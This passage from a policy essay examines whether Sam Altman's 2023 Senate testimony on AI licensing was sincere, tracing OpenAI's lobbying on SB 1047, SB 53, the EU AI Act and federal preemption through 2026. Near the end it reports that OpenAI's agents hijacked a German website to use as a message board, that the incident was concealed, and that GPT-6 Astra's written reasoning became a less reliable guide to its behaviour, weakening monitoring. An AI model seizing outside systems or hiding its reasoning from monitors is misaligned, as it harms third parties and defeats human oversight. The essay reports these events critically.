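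OpenAI's main remaining explanation for opposing SB 1047, which was mostly milder than the rule Altman had proposed, is that regulation should be federal rather than state. This is consistent with Altman's 2023 testimony. He asked Congress for a national regulator and never said that states should step in if Congress did nothing. Someone who wants one strict national rule can reasonably oppose a milder rule in one state, particularly if other states might follow with different ones.

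The bill's text partly addresses this concern. The bill would not have applied where federal law preempted it, so Congress could have overridden it at any time. It also would have required California's agency to keep its guidance consistent with that of the US AI Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. This would have reduced the risk of conflicting standards, though other states could still have written their own.

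The federal measures OpenAI endorsed in the letter are a bigger problem for its explanation. Kwon named three bills: one to give the US AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, one to widen access to research resources, and one on AI education. As he described them, none would have required a developer to test a model before releasing it. He did not mention licensing or offer to support the same duties in a federal law. His argument about competition with China would also apply to a federal licensing system, which could slow OpenAI at least as much as SB 1047. Altman had raised that risk in 2023 but still recommended licences.

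OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 therefore did not contradict Altman's Senate testimony, but the company's position had changed. In May 2023 he asked for a regulator that could stop a company from releasing a model. Fifteen months later, when a weaker set of binding rules was close to passing, OpenAI called for federal leadership in general terms and backed bills that would have imposed no comparable duty on it. Marcus objected that Li favoured regulation without saying what it should contain. That objection applies more strongly to OpenAI, because Altman had earlier made a specific proposal.

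### The veto and SB 53

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies (Office of the Governor, 2024). But he mainly criticized the bill's design. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* quoted his objection that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He also thought that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED's *California Blinks*.

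Newsom did not adopt OpenAI's main argument. He had approved more than a dozen other AI bills that year, and even Wiener, who called the veto a setback, welcomed his agreement that California had a role in reducing the risks (Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*). Newsom and Marcus both thought the bill was too narrow. Newsom was concerned about the range of models it covered and Marcus about the range of harms, but Marcus still wanted it signed.

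Marcus told KQED that the bill had been "watered down" and that its value was mainly symbolic. He said the veto signalled to Silicon Valley that it could "cause enormous chaos, and probably nobody's going to make them fix it". He blamed the wealth and power of the largest companies, which he thought few American politicians were willing to confront. Industry figures lobbied Newsom heavily, but on both sides, and his approval of the other bills suggests he was willing to accept some regulation of AI.

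After the veto, Newsom set up an expert working group on frontier models, and Wiener used its findings for a new bill, SB 53. The resulting law, California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), covers risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. It relies mainly on disclosure, requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Wiener's office presented it as a way to turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law. Late amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

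Companies fought SB 53 less openly than SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed it, and TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* reported that Silicon Valley no longer seemed to be fighting Wiener. But Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* found that technology companies were still "quietly pushing back". In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom with a more specific request than Kwon's a year earlier. It asked California to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice.

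Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. A month later, OpenAI promised Bonta that it would keep its headquarters in California. This is only weak evidence against Kwon's warning about companies and talent leaving, because SB 53 was milder than SB 1047 and the promise was one of OpenAI's concessions in exchange for the restructuring.

SB 53 is modest compared with what Marcus asked for in 2024. It protects whistleblowers, but it does not cover the everyday harms he thought SB 1047 neglected or require the annual outside audits that SB 1047 would have introduced. It did set a precedent, which was one of his main reasons for wanting SB 1047 signed. Senator Scott Wiener's office calls it the nation's first AI safety law, and New York followed with its own. Each new state law also increased the likelihood of the regulatory patchwork that Marcus and OpenAI had both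 warned about.

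## OpenAI's wider lobbying and the question of Altman's sincerity

Beyond SB 1047, Marcus's larger claim is that Altman told senators what they wanted to hear at the 2023 Senate hearing while his company worked against regulation. In a Guardian essay, *OpenAI's Sam Altman is becoming one of the most powerful people*, Marcus (2024) recalled the hearing and how thoroughly Altman had charmed Washington. His book *Taming Silicon Valley*, published the following month, extended the complaint to the whole industry. In an interview about the book, he told Hoffmann that AI development was not on "the best path", technically or morally.

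Marcus (2025) accused Altman of insincerity most directly in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, published on 16 May 2025, the second anniversary of the hearing. He asked whether Altman had meant any of what he said. "I believed him at the time, but I probably shouldn't have," he wrote. He now thought Altman was "phenomenal at reading the room" and willing to say things he did not mean.

A change of position alone does not prove that Altman was insincere in May 2023, since people change their minds and companies adjust when governments change. OpenAI's conduct around that date is better evidence of what he believed then than its conduct two years later.

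### The EU AI Act

In 2023 the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, which places heavy obligations on systems it classifies as high-risk. In September 2022, eight months before the hearing, OpenAI had sent European officials a white paper in which it argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk in themselves, even though customers could put them to high-risk uses. TIME published the paper in June 2023, so the senators could not have known about it when Altman testified.

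On 24 May 2023, eight days after the hearing, Altman said in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the European law but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave.

Marcus treats this as double-dealing, but OpenAI's requests in Brussels and Washington were fairly similar. Altman told Senator Hirono that licensing was not for existing models, and in the white paper OpenAI likewise asked Europe not to put its heaviest duties on such models by default. The difference is that Europe had a draft law that would have bound OpenAI, while Congress had no bill, so Altman risked nothing by asking for a licensing agency. The white paper is Marcus's best evidence from the period. It establishes that OpenAI was privately trying to narrow a real law, but not that Altman opposed the licences he recommended.

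Marcus also recalls Altman telling the senators that creators "need to benefit from this technology", and says OpenAI has since sought free training material and exemptions from copyright law. Altman's remark was too vague for these efforts to contradict it.

### The Senate hearing of May 2025

Altman testified before the Senate again on 8 May 2025, this time to the Commerce Committee. Its chair, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, opened by contrasting American entrepreneurial freedom with "the command and control policies of Europe". Altman said he found Cruz's remarks inspiring and added, "I don't want to live in Europe either."

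Cruz later asked how a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior government approval would affect America's chances in the AI race, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that senators also asked about a milder idea, having the National Institute of Standards and Technology set AI standards. "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful," Altman replied. He did say he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

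Cruz's wording encouraged that answer, but Altman had recommended licences in 2023, and a licence is a form of prior approval. This is the clearest reversal in Altman's statements to Congress.

Marcus goes too far in saying that Altman was now trying to block regulation "at every turn", since Altman left room for some federal rules. Lima-Strong also says Altman rejected proposals that developers vet their systems before release, which would mean he had abandoned his 2023 call for safety tests. But Cruz's question was about government approval, and a company can accept compulsory testing without accepting a need for government approval.

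### Preemption and the super PAC

OpenAI had by then asked for preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, proposed giving AI companies relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) reported that month that the leading AI companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to talking about growth and beating China. In introducing its August letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of laws from the 1,000 bills in state legislatures could slow innovation without making AI safer.

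Replacing state rules with a strong national regulator would have been consistent with Altman's 2023 testimony. The March 2025 proposal is much harder to reconcile with the testimony because it would have replaced binding state rules with voluntary cooperation.

The super PAC Leading the Future is separate from OpenAI's lobbying, although critics often treat it as part of that effort. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future launched that August with $100 million behind it, and that its backers included Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its stated goal, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026), is to elect candidates from both parties who support a federal AI policy over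 a state-by-state one.

The OpenAI-linked money came from Brockman and his wife. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that they promised $50 million and gave $25 million. In June 2026, OpenAI said Brockman was acting "in a personal capacity", and he told colleagues that he felt terrible about the distraction and had "no plans to donate more at this time". The New York Times reported at the end of September that he would not give the remaining $25 million. By July, several OpenAI employees had donated more than $200,000 to a super PAC set up to counter Leading the Future.

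Brockman himself tied his donations to OpenAI's mission in an interview with WIRED, according to a summary by Attack of the Fanboy. The donations have also been awkward for OpenAI, which backs New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI safety. Leading the Future campaigned against the Act's sponsor, Alex Bores, who lost his congressional primary. People trying to work out what OpenAI wants have good reason to look at both the company's positions and Brockman's donations. But a colleague's donations, made more than two years after the hearing, are very weak evidence of whether Altman was sincere at it.

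### Altman's financial interests

Marcus also accuses Altman of misleading the Senate about his financial interests. Altman told Senator Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI. Marcus objects that Altman held an indirect stake through Y Combinator and owned the OpenAI Startup Fund.

The Y Combinator holding is the stronger point. OpenAI later acknowledged on its website that Altman had an interest through a Y Combinator fund, which had made a small investment in OpenAI before he worked there full-time. He held no shares directly, so his answer was literally true if "equity" meant his own shares, but it was incomplete. Kennedy was asking whether Altman stood to make money, and would naturally have concluded that Altman had no financial interest in the company. Altman had a chance to correct this when Kennedy asked a follow-up question.

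The Startup Fund matters less, because it invested in other AI companies and gave Altman no shares in OpenAI. He was its legal owner, but OpenAI said the arrangement was temporary and that he had no financial interest in the fund. He gave up control in 2024, which Marcus says he did under pressure. His ownership was a governance problem that OpenAI should have disclosed more clearly, but it does not make his answer to Kennedy false.

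In September 2024, news organisations reported that OpenAI was discussing giving Altman a stake of about 7% as part of the restructuring. Altman denied that a giant stake was planned, and reports on the final terms in October 2025 said he received no shares. Receiving shares would have weakened the impression he gave that he was working for love and health insurance, but it would not have made his 2023 statement untrue.

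### Explanations other than insincerity

Altman's defenders can explain the change in his position without assuming he lied. The worry about China that he raised in 2023 came to dominate American AI policy. By 2025 the Republicans held the White House and the Senate, and Congress was unlikely to create a licensing agency, so OpenAI could reasonably stop asking for one.

That explains why Altman stopped campaigning for licences better than it explains why he called prior approval disastrous. It fits Marcus's theory equally well, because adjusting the message to whoever holds power is what Marcus means by reading the room. The shift since 2023 therefore doesn't show whether Altman is a pragmatist or never meant what he said.

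A second defence is that Altman only ever proposed licences for far more capable systems. That defence was good in 2025 but is weaker now. His 2023 examples of dangerous capabilities included escaping onto outside computers and helping to create biological agents. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) warned that AI systems were beginning to show abilities that raised concerns about biological misuse, autonomy and cyberattacks. The Hugging Face attack came a month later. Models now seem to be near or past the threshold Altman described, but OpenAI still opposes giving a regulator the power to block their release.

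OpenAI's support for state laws is better evidence in its favour. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI (2026) urged Newsom to sign SB 1119, a California bill to protect children who use companion chatbots. The bill requires age checks, risk assessments and independent audits. OpenAI wrote that the bill built on measures the company already supported, so backing it probably required little sacrifice.

OpenAI's endorsement of Illinois's SB 315 is more telling because the law requires outside audits of frontier developers. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* reported that Nathan Calvin of Encode, a critic of the company, was pleasantly surprised. The article also described the state campaign as a backup strategy, adopted because Congress was deadlocked.

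### OpenAI's position in late 2026

OpenAI now wants mandatory testing of the most capable models before their public release. Under its June 2026 blueprint, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body in the Commerce Department, would evaluate these models and recommend safety measures but would "not approve or block deployments". Developers would make the final decision and publish the findings and their response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, developers could release the model anyway.

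Altman made the same case in person that week, lobbying Congress to fund government testing and reject mandatory sign-off, according to unnamed people cited in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026). President Trump had just signed an order asking companies to submit models for voluntary testing up to 30 days before full release.

OpenAI (2026) wants Congress to preempt state laws on the same frontier risks, but only once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. This is a considerable change from March 2025, when it offered voluntary cooperation in exchange for preemption. In July, Lehane (2026) called a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan "a productive step forward" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. The draft would preempt state laws for three years. A safety group told Roll Call that it did too little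 about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

OpenAI went further on 9 September, when Lehane's (2026) *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* called for mandatory national safety rules before Congress adjourned and said states should keep legislating until then. Lehane endorsed four California bills, including SB 1119, and said OpenAI had declined to endorse some of them but reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. He also wanted governments to set shared standards for when AI development should slow or stop. Six days later, OpenAI backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that the company had never before supported a federal requirement for third-party audits.

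| | Government approval before release | Testing and audits | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Yes, for models above a capability threshold | Tests a model must pass, and independent audits | Nobody asked |
| March–May 2025 | No: "disastrous" | Voluntary cooperation; federal standards helpful but unnecessary | Relief from state laws |
| June 2026 | No | Compulsory federal evaluation and annual audits | Preempt them once a comprehensive federal framework exists |
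| September 2026 | Still no call for it, but governments should set standards for slowing or stopping development | Mandatory national rules, including independent assessment | Support selected laws until Congress acts |

OpenAI has returned to weaker versions of two of Altman's three recommendations to Kennedy, testing and audits, while still rejecting licensing. The lack of licensing matters because, as Institute for Security and Technology researchers point out, the evaluation would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff to finish it on time. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the plan "highly reasonable" but worries that penalties would be too small, that the government might not enforce the rules, and that Congress might never act again once it had preempted the states.

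The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) suggests that OpenAI is acting out of self-interest, since large laboratories already do everything on its list while smaller ones would have to build a department to comply. Lehane answers that the rules should cover only a handful of well-funded laboratories. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, argues that even as OpenAI's positions shift, what consistently matters to the company is who writes the rules. That reading is plausible, and it doesn't require Altman to have been lying in 2023, when he was also offering to help write the rules.

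### Marcus's call to pause OpenAI

On 4 September 2026, five days before Lehane's announcement, Marcus called on Congress to investigate OpenAI and consider sanctioning or pausing it (*Pause OpenAI, now*, 2026). He suggested receivership, in which an outsider takes control of a company, usually one close to bankruptcy, until its main problems are fixed. He said he would not trust OpenAI until it replaced Altman and Brockman. He also put the chance of a major cyber incident attributable to OpenAI within a year at well over 50%.

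Marcus gave four reasons:

1. Altman could not be trusted. Marcus cited his own Guardian essay and an investigation by Ronan Farrow in The New Yorker, an article of about 18,000 words on Altman's trustworthiness, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*.
2. OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, although its own data suggested that the model's written reasoning was a less reliable guide to its behaviour. Safety researchers read such reasoning for signs that a model is about to do something harmful.
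3. A prominent former employee had published an essay that Marcus read as asking the public to accept that rogue AI was here to stay.
4. OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website and used it as a message board, and company officials had reportedly known for weeks without saying so.

Only the first reason draws on the testimony, and only indirectly. Marcus does not mention the 2023 hearing, the restructuring or SB 1047 in making his case. He writes that he called for a pause because of the fourth reason, the concealed incident.

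The third reason is the weakest, since a former employee does not speak for OpenAI. The second has support from inside the company. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as doubting that any laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Lehane responded that OpenAI had begun monitoring everything Astra did, including its written reasoning, though this helps less if the model can reason without writing its thoughts down. He also proposed a law requiring companies to notify organisations promptly when a model breaches their security and gains access to protected systems. Such a law might have forced OpenAI to tell the German site's owners.

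Marcus's call for an investigation therefore does not depend on whether what Altman told the Senate was true and complete. His demand for new leadership depends more on his long-standing view of Altman's character, because a company can fix its security without changing its chief executive. Receivership is the least developed of his proposals. He does not say on what legal grounds a court could impose it on OpenAI, and he does not discuss the Foundation's existing power to halt a release.

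Members of Congress were reaching similar conclusions from the incidents alone. A letter published by Rep. Casar's office called for oversight hearings and a full investigation of the Hugging Face attack. International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026) reported on 10 September that the Senate was investigating OpenAI.
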